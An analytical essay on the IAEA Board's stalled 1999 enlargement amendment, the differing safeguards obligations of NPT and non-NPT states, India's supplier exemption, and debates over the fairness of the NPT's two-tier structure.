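Member states were slow to agree on the Board's size. At a meeting in May 1995, 48 of them discussed the options. Sixteen opposed any change, sixteen gave no view, and the other sixteen split among three plans. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43.

The amendment would give more states a voice, including some developing ones, but five of the eight new seats would be designated and three elected. The Board would then have 18 designated members and 25 elected ones, and the share of seats given for technical capacity would rise from 37 to 42 per cent. If every member voted, the designated states would need four elected allies to pass a resolution, one fewer than today.

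Twenty-seven years later the amendment is still not in force, because it must meet two conditions. Two-thirds of all member states must formally accept it. The Board must also adopt a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm that list, each by 90 per cent of those present and voting. In a leaflet urging governments to accept the amendment, the IAEA's legal office describes reaching two-thirds as only "a first step".

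The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) gives the date of every acceptance up to June 2025, so readers can work out the count for earlier years.

| | August 2007 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances needed | 96 | 120 |
| Acceptances received | 47 | 68 |
| Still missing | 49 | 52 |

In almost eighteen years, 21 more states accepted the amendment, but the number of acceptances still needed rose by three. The threshold is two-thirds of the current membership, so it rises by two for every three states that join the agency. Over that period it rose by about 1.3 a year, while about 1.2 states a year accepted the amendment.

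The pace has picked up slightly. Four states accepted between August 2023 and June 2025, a little over two a year. At that rate, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about 24 years, until 2049, if no more states joined the agency. New members will probably delay that date by raising the threshold, but the world has only about 195 states, so the threshold cannot go much above 130. Reaching 130 would take until about 2053 at the recent pace, or until the late 2070s at the average pace since 2007.

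Straight-line forecasts like these are crude because governments can act in waves. Twenty-five states accepted by the end of 2001, but none did between August 2014 and June 2018. A determined campaign could quickly increase the pace of acceptances.

The list of acceptances also gives some reason to doubt that rich countries are holding up the reform. All 23 states that a 1997 draft assigned to Western Europe have accepted. So have eight of the thirteen states now in designated seats, all but the United States, Russia, China, India and Australia. African states had campaigned for more seats since the 1950s, but only eight of about 50 African members have accepted. Egypt has not, although its ambassador wrote to the Board's chair in 1999 to offer the African Group's support. Even if every other African member accepted, the total number of acceptances would be about 110.

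The second condition may be part of the explanation. A government has little reason to spend parliamentary time on an amendment that still could not take effect until a list was agreed.

### Members without an area

The list is difficult because the states in each area, not the agency's secretariat, decide who belongs to it. In August 2023 Kazakhstan circulated the names of 17 agency members that belonged to no area. They included Israel, all five former Soviet republics of Central Asia, and seven states in South East Asia and the Pacific, from Brunei to Vanuatu.

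States that belong to no area group cannot stand for election to the Board at all, which is a more basic grievance than Africa's long wait for a turn. In 1997 the Board's chair argued that this exclusion was contrary to the Statute's principle of sovereign equality and proposed a list assigning states to areas "on the basis of geographical proximity". The list put both Israel and Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia. To make this easier to accept, Israel was to promise not to seek a Board seat for four years.

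The promise was not enough. A year earlier, Iran and Pakistan had objected to a General Conference statement that every member should belong to an area, because they believed an Israeli draft resolution was behind it. Morocco defended the statement, though its ambassador also cited South Africa, which was readmitted to the African Group after apartheid, as an example for Israel. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab states that they could accept "any solution" that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a just and comprehensive peace.

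The 90 per cent rule came out of this dispute, through an exchange of letters reprinted in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999). Japan's draft had required two-thirds majorities for the list, and the consent of any state that a later change would move to another area. The Board's chair, Miroslav Gregorič of Slovenia, suggested raising the majorities to 90 per cent and dropping the consent requirement. The final text also required any area affected by a later change to agree to it by consensus. Israel preferred Japan's version but said it could accept the new one.

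According to a note attached to Gregorič's proposal, four votes on the Board, or about ten in the General Conference, would be enough to block a list. The agency has more than ten Arab members, so they can reject any list that places Israel among them. The list cannot omit Israel, because the amendment requires it to include every member. A dispute over where one country belongs can therefore hold up eight Board seats, most of which are unrelated to the Middle East.

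Attempts to solve the problem have had little success. In 2023 the General Conference voted by 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the areas to be flexible, and endorsed a "Group of Friends of Arealess States". In 2024 the Friends proposed that an area that left an application unanswered should give up one of its elected seats to an arealess state, on a one-time basis. Another of their papers suggested an area for each of the 17 states, with Israel in Western Europe. Neither idea gained wide support. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some replied that even the existence of a list would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

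Kazakhstan got into the Far East group another way, by challenging the Philippines for the group's seat in 2025. Under the deal that ended the contest, the group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for its case to be decided separately from Kyrgyzstan's, possibly so that any member who wanted to keep it out would have to say so fairly openly. Sovereign equality had supported Kazakhstan's claim throughout, but the prospect of a contested election on the conference floor seems to have made the difference.

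Kazakhstan's new area shows how little geography determines where a state is placed. Over the years, different drafts had put it in the Middle East and South Asia area and in Eastern Europe, but it ended up in the Far East. The twelve states that still have no area may find its tactic hard to copy, because a small Pacific island state has less to bargain with than the world's largest uranium producer.

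### Who stood in the way

Mayhew concludes that developing countries have mostly pressed for a larger Board and developed countries have mostly resisted or delayed it. The record before 1999 supports this well. By 1981 the United States, Canada and several others were saying openly that the Board did not need to grow at all.

Developing countries also obstructed one another from the beginning. In 1956, when four African and Asian states asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, Mexico warned that Latin America would demand the same. The request failed; South Africa later said the vote was tied. In 1961 Argentina was the only Board member to say it would vote against two more elected seats, because it feared for Latin America's share. Chile made a similar complaint about Spain's plan in 1985. When the chair proposed the 1997 package, Sudan submitted a rival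 text for the African Group, and Morocco, itself an African state, had its own.

The letters of 1999 show the same divisions within a single area. India, writing for the Middle East and South Asia group, said that the first list and any later change should require consensus in the areas affected. Iraq wanted unanimity. Syria rejected the 90 per cent rule as an unacceptable precedent and asked for a two-thirds majority of all members. Each position would have protected its author against a different outcome, and none defended the advanced states' privileges.

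This weakens the claim that the designated states alone keep the Board as it is. Because reform needs the approval of two-thirds of the membership, every region can hold out for a better share, and most have done so. The states already on the Board benefit from the deadlock, whether or not they caused it.

Since 2015 Iran has attacked the arrangement itself. Its delegates have told the General Conference that the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states leaves the Conference, the more representative body, subordinate to a Board on which most members can never sit. "Never" is an exaggeration, since any state assigned to one of the IAEA's geographical areas can eventually be elected. But "self-perpetuating" is fair, because each Board chooses some of the next Board's members and mostly picks the same states.

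The United Kingdom answered that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body". That description fits most of the Board's powers, but it makes the Board's membership a more pressing question. The United States said that the 1999 resolution was the appropriate way to change the Board's composition, but as of June 2025 neither it nor Iran had accepted the amendment that the resolution approved.

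## Who must accept inspection

A state's safeguards agreement determines what it has to show inspectors, and these agreements differ more than the seats on the Board do. Togo must account to the agency for all its nuclear material in peaceful use, while France must account only for the material it has offered for safeguards.

### Three agreements and a protocol

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the IAEA has three types of safeguards agreement: comprehensive agreements for the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, voluntary offers for its five nuclear-weapon states, and facility-specific (or "item-specific") agreements for states outside the treaty. A state can add the Additional Protocol to any of them.

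The numbers below are for the end of 2025 and come from the agency's latest annual safeguards statement, which Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority summarised in *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026).

| | Comprehensive agreement | Additional Protocol | Voluntary offer | Facility-specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 182 | 144, of which 138 have a comprehensive agreement | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | India, Israel, Pakistan |
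| What it covers | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Related sites and activities, including some with no nuclear material | Civilian material and facilities that the state offers | Named facilities, material and equipment |
| Who chooses the sites | No one; every site with such material counts | The agency requests access | The state makes a list and the agency picks from it | The state and the agency agree on a list |
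| Can material be withdrawn? | Not for weapons; possibly for uses such as submarine fuel | The main agreement decides | Yes, at the state's choice | Not freely, though the state may substitute equivalent material |
| What counts as a breach | Diversion, undeclared material, or obstruction that prevents verification | A false or missing declaration, or refused access | Removing material outside the agreed procedure, or obstructing inspection at a selected site | Using a listed item for a forbidden military purpose |

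Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors check the state's declarations by weighing, sampling, sealing and filming. For each part of a plant, they draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because no plant can measure tonnes of uranium perfectly. The agency judges it against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

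Under the model agreement of 1972, the Board can report a state without proof that the state has diverted anything, if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The state therefore bears much of the burden of showing that its material is where it should be.

Even a comprehensive agreement lets a state take some nuclear material out of normal safeguards. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so Article 14 of the standard agreement allows a state to withdraw material for uses such as submarine reactors, after making arrangements with the agency. No state has yet used the clause, but Australia may be the first. *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) mentions continuing consultations on an "Article 14 arrangement" for the country's planned nuclear-powered submarines.

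The Additional Protocol dates from 1997. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it had declared, some of it at the same sites. The protocol requires a state to report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and some research that uses no nuclear material. It also gives inspectors access to places outside declared plants, often at 24 hours' notice.

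According to the IAEA, all five nuclear-weapon states have a protocol in force, as does India, alone among the three states with facility-specific agreements. But these protocols are much weaker than the standard one. The United States can refuse access to activities of direct national security significance under its protocol. India's deals mostly with exports and gives inspectors no general right to visit undeclared sites.

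Voluntary offers are based on the IAEA Statute, not the NPT. Article III of the Statute allows the agency to apply safeguards "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy. Each of the five made its request on its own terms. Under the American agreement, for example, inspectors check that material has not left the selected facilities except as the agreement permits.

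Facility-specific agreements follow the agency's older, pre-NPT system. They usually began when a supplier would sell a reactor only if the buyer accepted inspection of it and the material it produced. India, Israel and Pakistan can build an uninspected plant beside an inspected one without breaching such an agreement. For the items it covers, however, a facility-specific agreement is in one respect stricter than a comprehensive one, because it commonly forbids any military use, including as submarine fuel.

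### What the agency checked in 2025

The agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The results depended heavily on the type of agreement.

Of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, 75 received the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, the agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

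For the 44 states with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency draws conclusions only about declared material. It drew this narrower conclusion for 32 of them. For Iran, it could do so only for facilities that the military attacks of June 2025 had not affected. It drew no conclusion for the remaining eleven, which still use the original version of a protocol for states with little or no nuclear material. That version suspends most inspection rights, and in 2005 the Board decided to replace it.

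Three NPT parties had no safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, as the EU noted in the EEAS statement of June 2026, leaving only Equatorial Guinea without one.

For the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA concluded that the material it was safeguarding at selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明* (Japan Atomic Energy Agency, 2026) reports only ten such facilities across all five states in each of 2023 and 2024. The IAEA says its field work in 2024 covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide.

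The five nuclear-weapon states open far more than ten buildings to inspection. The American list of eligible facilities alone has run to nearly 300. The agency picks very few of them because its budget is limited and it learns more from inspecting a state that has renounced nuclear weapons. The five do have to allow less inspection than other states, but the gap in actual inspections is wider, partly because of the agency's own priorities.

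### The same kind of plant in Japan and Britain

The difference is clearest at an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Reactor fuel needs about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and a bomb about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both.

Japan's commercial plant is at Rokkasho, in the north of the main island. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reported that the country's enrichment facilities held 647 tonnes of natural uranium, 11,939 tonnes of depleted uranium and 230 tonnes of enriched uranium at the end of 2025. If the enriched uranium averaged 4 per cent uranium-235, the average across Japan's fuel-processing plants, it contained about nine tonnes of the isotope. That is roughly 120 times the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, which is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

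All of this material has to be in the accounts. Inspectors check that none is missing, that the operator is not secretly feeding in extra uranium, and that no centrifuges are producing highly enriched uranium. They weigh cylinders, take samples, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal the enrichment level. Japan's own inspectors visit too, partly to accompany the IAEA's. National safeguards inspections of the six plants that enrich uranium or make it into fuel took 336 person-days in 2025, 52 more than in 2024.

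Britain's plant, at Capenhurst near Chester, belongs to Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners that also enriches uranium in Germany and the Netherlands. Britain has put Capenhurst on its list, and the IAEA has selected it for inspection for many years. Inspectors there use much the same methods as at Rokkasho.

The legal rules for the two plants are quite different. Suppose a large cylinder of enriched uranium leaves each plant for a weapons programme. In Japan the removal would be a diversion even if it were documented. If Japan concealed it and could not account for the cylinder, the case could go to the Board. Britain could notify the agency that it was withdrawing the material for national security reasons, and the agency could still conclude that Britain had kept its agreement. The British government said in 1998 that it would withdraw only small quantities unsuitable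 for explosives and would publish the details, but a later government could reverse that policy.

The agency could stop inspecting Britain's enrichment plant at Capenhurst to save money, because it chooses which sites to inspect from a list Britain provides, but it cannot drop the plant at Rokkasho from Japan's obligations. If each country secretly built a second enrichment plant, Japan would be in breach as soon as it failed to report the design, while Britain would not have to report the design of a military plant.

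Urenco's German and Dutch plants have the same inspection obligations as Japan's Rokkasho plant. The obligations at each Urenco plant depend on whether the host country had exploded a nuclear device by the end of 1966, so they differ within the same company.

### What the non-aligned parties want

The non-aligned states that belong to the NPT set out their complaints in two working papers for the treaty's 2026 review conference. They submitted both in April 2025 as a separate group, without India and Pakistan.

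The first complaint concerns the nuclear-weapon states. *Verification* (2025), a paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, calls on them to place "all their nuclear facilities" under full-scope safeguards. Each state would sign an agreement with the IAEA. The agency would then check that the state was not passing weapons or restricted nuclear technology to others, collect baseline data for disarmament, and prevent further diversion of civilian material to weapons.

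The proposal would do more than give Britain the same duties as Japan. Comprehensive agreements like Japan's cover material in peaceful use, whereas "all" facilities would seem to include warhead factories and military reactors. Inspectors at those sites could learn how to build a bomb, so the inspections would create a proliferation risk. The group does not explain how it would avoid this.

It also asks the five to declare all their weapons-grade material to the agency and place what they no longer need for weapons under permanent supervision. That would be easier, because inspectors can measure a sealed container of surplus plutonium without seeing how a warhead works.

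The second complaint is that voluntary measures tend to turn into obligations. In *Safeguards* (2025), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT insists on "a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures". The main example is the Additional Protocol, which the NPT does not require. The EU regards it as "indispensable" and says that a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol is the current standard of verification.

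Without an additional protocol, the IAEA can say little about hidden nuclear activities, which were the problem in Iraq. But a state that declines the protocol has broken no promise, and suppliers can still restrict what they sell it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, made a protocol a normal condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group allowed a regional inspection arrangement as an interim alternative. This suited Argentina and Brazil, which had no protocol but inspect each other's plants, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) notes. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil had ruled out accepting further treaty restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

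The first two complaints are in some tension. The group wants the five to make their voluntary offers binding, but objects when anyone asks the same of its own members. It could answer that its members gave up weapons and accepted full inspection decades ago, so the five should make the next concession. That is reasonable, but it does not show that a protocol is unnecessary.

The third complaint is about states outside the treaty. The group says these states should join unconditionally as non-nuclear-weapon states, and nobody should supply them with nuclear material or technology unless they accept comprehensive safeguards. It also wants suppliers to lift restrictions on treaty members that already have such safeguards. Otherwise, a country that renounced weapons could still have more trouble buying equipment than one that refused to renounce them.

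### Inspecting a state that may have the bomb

A common reply to the first complaint is that full inspection of a nuclear-weapon state would reveal very little. Safeguards are meant to detect a state turning civilian material into a weapon. The United States and Russia each have tens of tonnes of military plutonium, so neither needs to divert eight kilograms from a power station. Even if inspectors accounted for all the nuclear material at every American reactor, they would not learn how many warheads the country had or whether it was building more.

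Full inspection would also be expensive. The five nuclear-weapon states have more than half of the world's power reactors, so the agency would have to hire many more inspectors or move them from countries where a diversion would matter more. The non-aligned group wants the agency to keep respecting the "differentiated nature" of members' financial obligations, which protects poorer states from paying a full share. Richer states, including several of the five, would therefore have to pay most of the bill.

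Supporters of wider inspection have two answers. One is that the burden should be equal. Inspections take up staff time, can interrupt production and may expose trade secrets, so they put firms in non-nuclear-weapon states at a disadvantage. West Germany and Japan worried about this during the treaty negotiations. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. Those promises led to the voluntary agreements.

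Fair competition mainly requires inspecting plants that compete for the same customers, not every nuclear facility. Capenhurst is one such plant and is already inspected. The argument is stronger for adding other commercial enrichment and fuel plants than for sending inspectors to every reactor in France.

The other answer concerns future disarmament. If a nuclear-weapon state ever gave up its arsenal, others would want to know that it had kept nothing back, and inspectors would have to reconstruct how much material it had produced over many decades. An early test was South Africa, which dismantled six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. Inspectors spent about two years checking the operating records of its enrichment plants against the remaining material before they reported no sign that the declared stock was incomplete. South Africa had a small programme, recent records and a cooperative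 government, whereas the American and Russian programmes began in the 1940s and were vastly larger.

This is a good reason to begin keeping verified accounts early, above all at enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium stores. Accounts for civilian power reactors would help less, because most weapons material came from military plants. The five nuclear-weapon states could also take the cheaper step of giving up the right to withdraw material once it is under safeguards. That would require no additional inspections at the selected sites, and it would make Britain's 1998 policy binding on all five.

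### India's exemption

India is the hardest case for the rule that states outside the NPT should gain nothing from staying out. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 they agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any country that the NPT doesn't recognize as a nuclear-weapon state unless it had comprehensive safeguards, and in 1995 the NPT's parties endorsed the same condition for new supply arrangements.

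In 2005 the United States and India agreed on an exception. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, sign a protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The IAEA Board approved the new safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. On 6 September the suppliers' group, which then had 45 members, exempted India from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted. Because the group works by consensus, any of them could have blocked the exemption, but none did.

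India could then buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its nuclear weapons and leaving eight power reactors uninspected. To get much the same access to the market, Brazil had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons and open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.

Critics added that the exemption could indirectly help India make bombs. India was short of uranium at the time, and importing fuel for its inspected reactors would let it keep more of its own uranium for the uninspected ones and for military use. Inspectors could not prevent this even if they accounted for every imported kilogram, because the benefit would come from the domestic uranium that the imports replaced.

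The case for the exemption starts with the fact that India was not going to disarm in order to buy reactors. It had never signed the NPT, so it was not breaking a treaty promise. The deal gave inspectors access to plants they had never been allowed to see. Refusing it would have preserved the rule but kept inspectors out of those plants.

The number of inspected facilities rose, but it is therefore a poor measure of the deal. Inspecting some Indian reactors does not limit the rest, and the deal did not require India to stop producing material for weapons. That requirement would have made the exemption much easier to defend. The suppliers gave up their strongest bargaining tool for commitments that did little to limit the weapons programme.

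The exemption also caused trouble because the suppliers granted it to India by name and set no general conditions that other countries could try to meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China has continued to build reactors there anyway, arguing that they are covered by an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004. India's privileges also have limits. The 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology require the buyer to belong to the NPT, and China has opposed India's application to join the suppliers' group.

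The non-aligned states were not united over India. South Africa, which belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, joined the group's 2008 consensus to make an exception for India. The movement's 2025 paper makes no such exception, but it cannot reverse the group's decision.

### The date and the amendment rule

India could not have joined the NPT and kept its weapons, because it tested its first device after 1 January 1967, the cut-off date in Article IX. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to test a bomb to qualify.

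The rule also prevents a state from losing the higher status. The definition depends only on a past explosion, so Britain would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty if it dismantled its last warhead. The treaty would not oblige it to accept comprehensive safeguards, although the other parties would surely insist on them as part of any disarmament agreement.

Changing the date, or extending the duty of inspection to the five, would require amending the treaty under Article VIII. Any party can propose an amendment, and the three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and Russia) must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. Approval needs a majority of all the parties, about 96 votes, including the votes of all five and of every party that was on the Board when the proposal was circulated.

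All 35 members of the 2026–27 Board except India belong to the NPT, and any one of those 34 states could block an amendment circulated now. Five are the nuclear-weapon states, and the other 29 range from Germany and Japan to Togo and Honduras.

The same states can also block the amendment at ratification, because it takes effect only after a majority of parties, including all 34, have ratified it. If an amendment were circulated during Togo's term on the Board, Togo could still block it after leaving, for as long as it remained pending. An amendment that took effect would bind only the parties that had ratified it. The parties have never amended the NPT.

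Some of these vetoes protect the states without nuclear weapons. Germany could block an amendment that gave the five nuclear-weapon states more privileges, and Malaysia could block one that made the Additional Protocol compulsory. But the treaty gave the nuclear-weapon states fewer duties from the start, so a rule that makes every change difficult protects their advantage. Unequal duty is in this respect harder to remedy than unequal voice, because no state can veto an amendment to the IAEA Statute.

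Much of the inspection gap could be closed without amending the treaty. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could ask the agency, under Article III of the Statute, to safeguard all its civilian facilities, and could agree never to withdraw them. India's 2008 agreement offers a partial model. Once India lists a facility, safeguards normally continue until India and the agency jointly decide it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The agreement also mentions unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail, which leaves some doubt about how firm the commitment is. Even so, India has less freedom to remove a listed reactor from safeguards than the United States has to remove one from its voluntary list.

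## Is the two-tier treaty unfair?

Japan has far greater obligations to inspectors at its enrichment plant than Britain has at its own, but unequal duties are not unjust in themselves. For example, the law allows only surgeons to cut people open. Few people object, because the rule protects patients and anyone who completes the training can qualify. The NPT's distinction is harder to defend. States qualified for the upper tier by exploding a nuclear device before 1967, which is no evidence of special prudence, and no other state can qualify now.

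Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) defines justice as an equitable sharing of benefits and burdens, and fairness as treating like cases alike. On this view, unequal rules can be just if the inequality has a principled basis. Defenders of the treaty say its inequality has one because states consented to it and received something in return, because it is temporary, and because everyone is safer with fewer nuclear powers. Consent, exchange and a time limit would make the treaty a fair deal. Safety, by contrast, could justify keeping the treaty even if the deal was a bad one.

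### Consent and its alternatives

The NPT binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and France and China stayed out until 1992. The states that did join also helped shape the terms. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, as Baldus, Müller and Wunderlich recount in *The global nuclear order and the crisis of the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2022). Other governments bargained for the provisions on peaceful energy and disarmament.

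But consent is weak evidence of fairness if the alternatives were bad. In 1968 the nuclear powers were going to keep their weapons whether or not Ghana or Peru signed, and from 1992 most exporters would not have sold a reactor to a country that stayed out. Some governments also joined under direct pressure. The Soviet Union pushed North Korea into the treaty in 1985, and South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up a weapons programme.

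India made a similar complaint about the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. Jaswant Singh, who was advising India's prime minister on foreign affairs, called this requirement coercive in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), which defended the nuclear tests India had carried out that May. India has still not signed the treaty, so a large country could evidently refuse, but smaller countries were less able to.

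Nuclear arsenals already existed when the treaty was written. A country with no prospect of building a bomb gave up very little by renouncing one, and it gained the same promise from its neighbours. Sweden, which had worked on a weapon until the 1960s, gave up more. These states should keep their word because they agreed to the treaty, but whether the terms were fair depends on what they received in return.

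### Reactors and disarmament talks

Article IV of the treaty affirmed the right of states without nuclear weapons to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) calls this an integral part of the "grand bargain" and says that exporters still restrict sales to developing countries.

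Most of the argument is about enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can also produce material for a bomb. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo both in exchange for American nuclear cooperation, and many arms controllers wanted the same terms for future buyers. Tannenwald writes that this looks to states without enrichment plants like the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge. In 2013 South Korea asked the United States for the freedom to enrich and reprocess that Japan already had, but did not get it.

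The exporters have a safety reason for their caution. Article IV also requires any peaceful programme to conform with the ban on acquiring weapons, so it is hard to read the article as a right to buy any machine from any seller. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations. For most of the others, the practical benefits are in medicine, farming and research, which these restrictions affect much less. This part of the exchange disappoints some states, but they did receive something.

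Disarmament is the more serious problem. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, interpreted Article VI's duty to negotiate in good faith. The General Assembly had asked only whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges found such use "scarcely reconcilable" with the laws of war. But they could not decide whether threat or use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on that passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

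They then agreed unanimously that Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion. Talking was not enough, because states had a duty "to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

This reading helps the non-nuclear states, but it has limits. An advisory opinion is not binding, and the article mentions pursuing negotiations, not finishing them. In practice, no state can conclude a disarmament treaty alone, so each of the five can blame the others for the lack of one, and they regularly do. In the *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (2026)*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs blamed a "nuclear superpower" for worsening the conditions for disarmament, while the United States pointed to China's growing arsenal.

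In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, asked the International Court of Justice for a binding judgment that all nine nuclear-armed states had failed to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court never considered whether Britain had negotiated in good faith.

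The exchange is therefore enforced unevenly, whatever the right reading of Article VI. If a non-nuclear-weapon state cannot account for eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's inspectors will ask where it went, and the Board can report the state to the Security Council. A nuclear-weapon state that builds a hundred more warheads answers to a review conference that meets every five years and needs that state's agreement to make decisions. No agency monitors disarmament, and Tannenwald notes that the nuclear powers have firmly rejected proposals for one.

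### The extension of 1995

When the NPT's first 25 years ran out, the parties could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A Canadian proposal for indefinite extension had more than a hundred sponsors, already a majority of the parties. Indonesia and ten other states preferred rolling 25-year periods, which would have given the non-nuclear states a chance every 25 years to ask what the five nuclear states had done.

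In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, as part of a package that also included a stronger review process, a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Egypt and other Arab states had made the resolution a condition of their support because Israel remained outside the treaty. The timing also helped. The United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads, South Africa had given up its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to send theirs to Russia. Many governments expected the cuts to continue.

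Singh overstates the effect of the extension when he argues that it made five arsenals legitimate forever and left India "no option" but to become an open nuclear power. India was not a party to the treaty, so the extension did not change its legal position. Article VI also remained in force, and non-aligned governments have argued ever since that making the treaty permanent did not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons forever.

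The non-nuclear states lost some leverage, though the loss is easy to exaggerate. Few of their governments could have credibly threatened to let the treaty lapse, because that would have released their neighbours from their promises not to build nuclear weapons, as well as embarrassing the five nuclear-weapon states. Extending the treaty for successive fixed periods would have offered a milder form of pressure.

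Later events gave the critics better evidence. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and thirteen practical steps towards doing so. By 2005 the United States and some others no longer accepted those steps as commitments. Egypt's ambassador said in 2009 that Middle Eastern states felt they had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". A conference on the Middle East zone, planned for 2012, did not take place, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013.

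Both sides can cite the number of warheads, depending on the period they choose. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than 80 per cent. The five can fairly call this real disarmament, most of it American and Russian.

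But the total includes about 2,440 retired warheads. The other 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The total can therefore keep falling as states dismantle retired warheads, even while usable arsenals grow. About 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and more than 2,000 of these were on high alert.

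| State | Recent direction |
|---|---|
| United States and Russia | About 83 per cent of usable warheads; stockpiles roughly stable in 2025, with increases in deployment likely |
| China | About 620 warheads, the fastest-growing arsenal |
| France | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 and stopped publication of the total |
| United Kingdom | Raised its ceiling in 2021; the stockpile should grow |

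The weakest part of the defence is now the claim that the inequality is temporary. Tannenwald accepts that it may last a long time, as long as it eventually ends. But fifty-six years after the NPT took effect, none of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises has set a date for giving up its weapons, and several are adding to their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

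### Safer, but not equally safe

In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Christopher Ford, who later headed the US State Department's nonproliferation bureau, argues that fairness is the wrong test for the treaty. Nuclear war could threaten human civilisation, he writes, so an unfair arrangement that prevents it is "a perfectly good solution". Giving the bomb to more countries would distribute it more fairly but make the world more dangerous.

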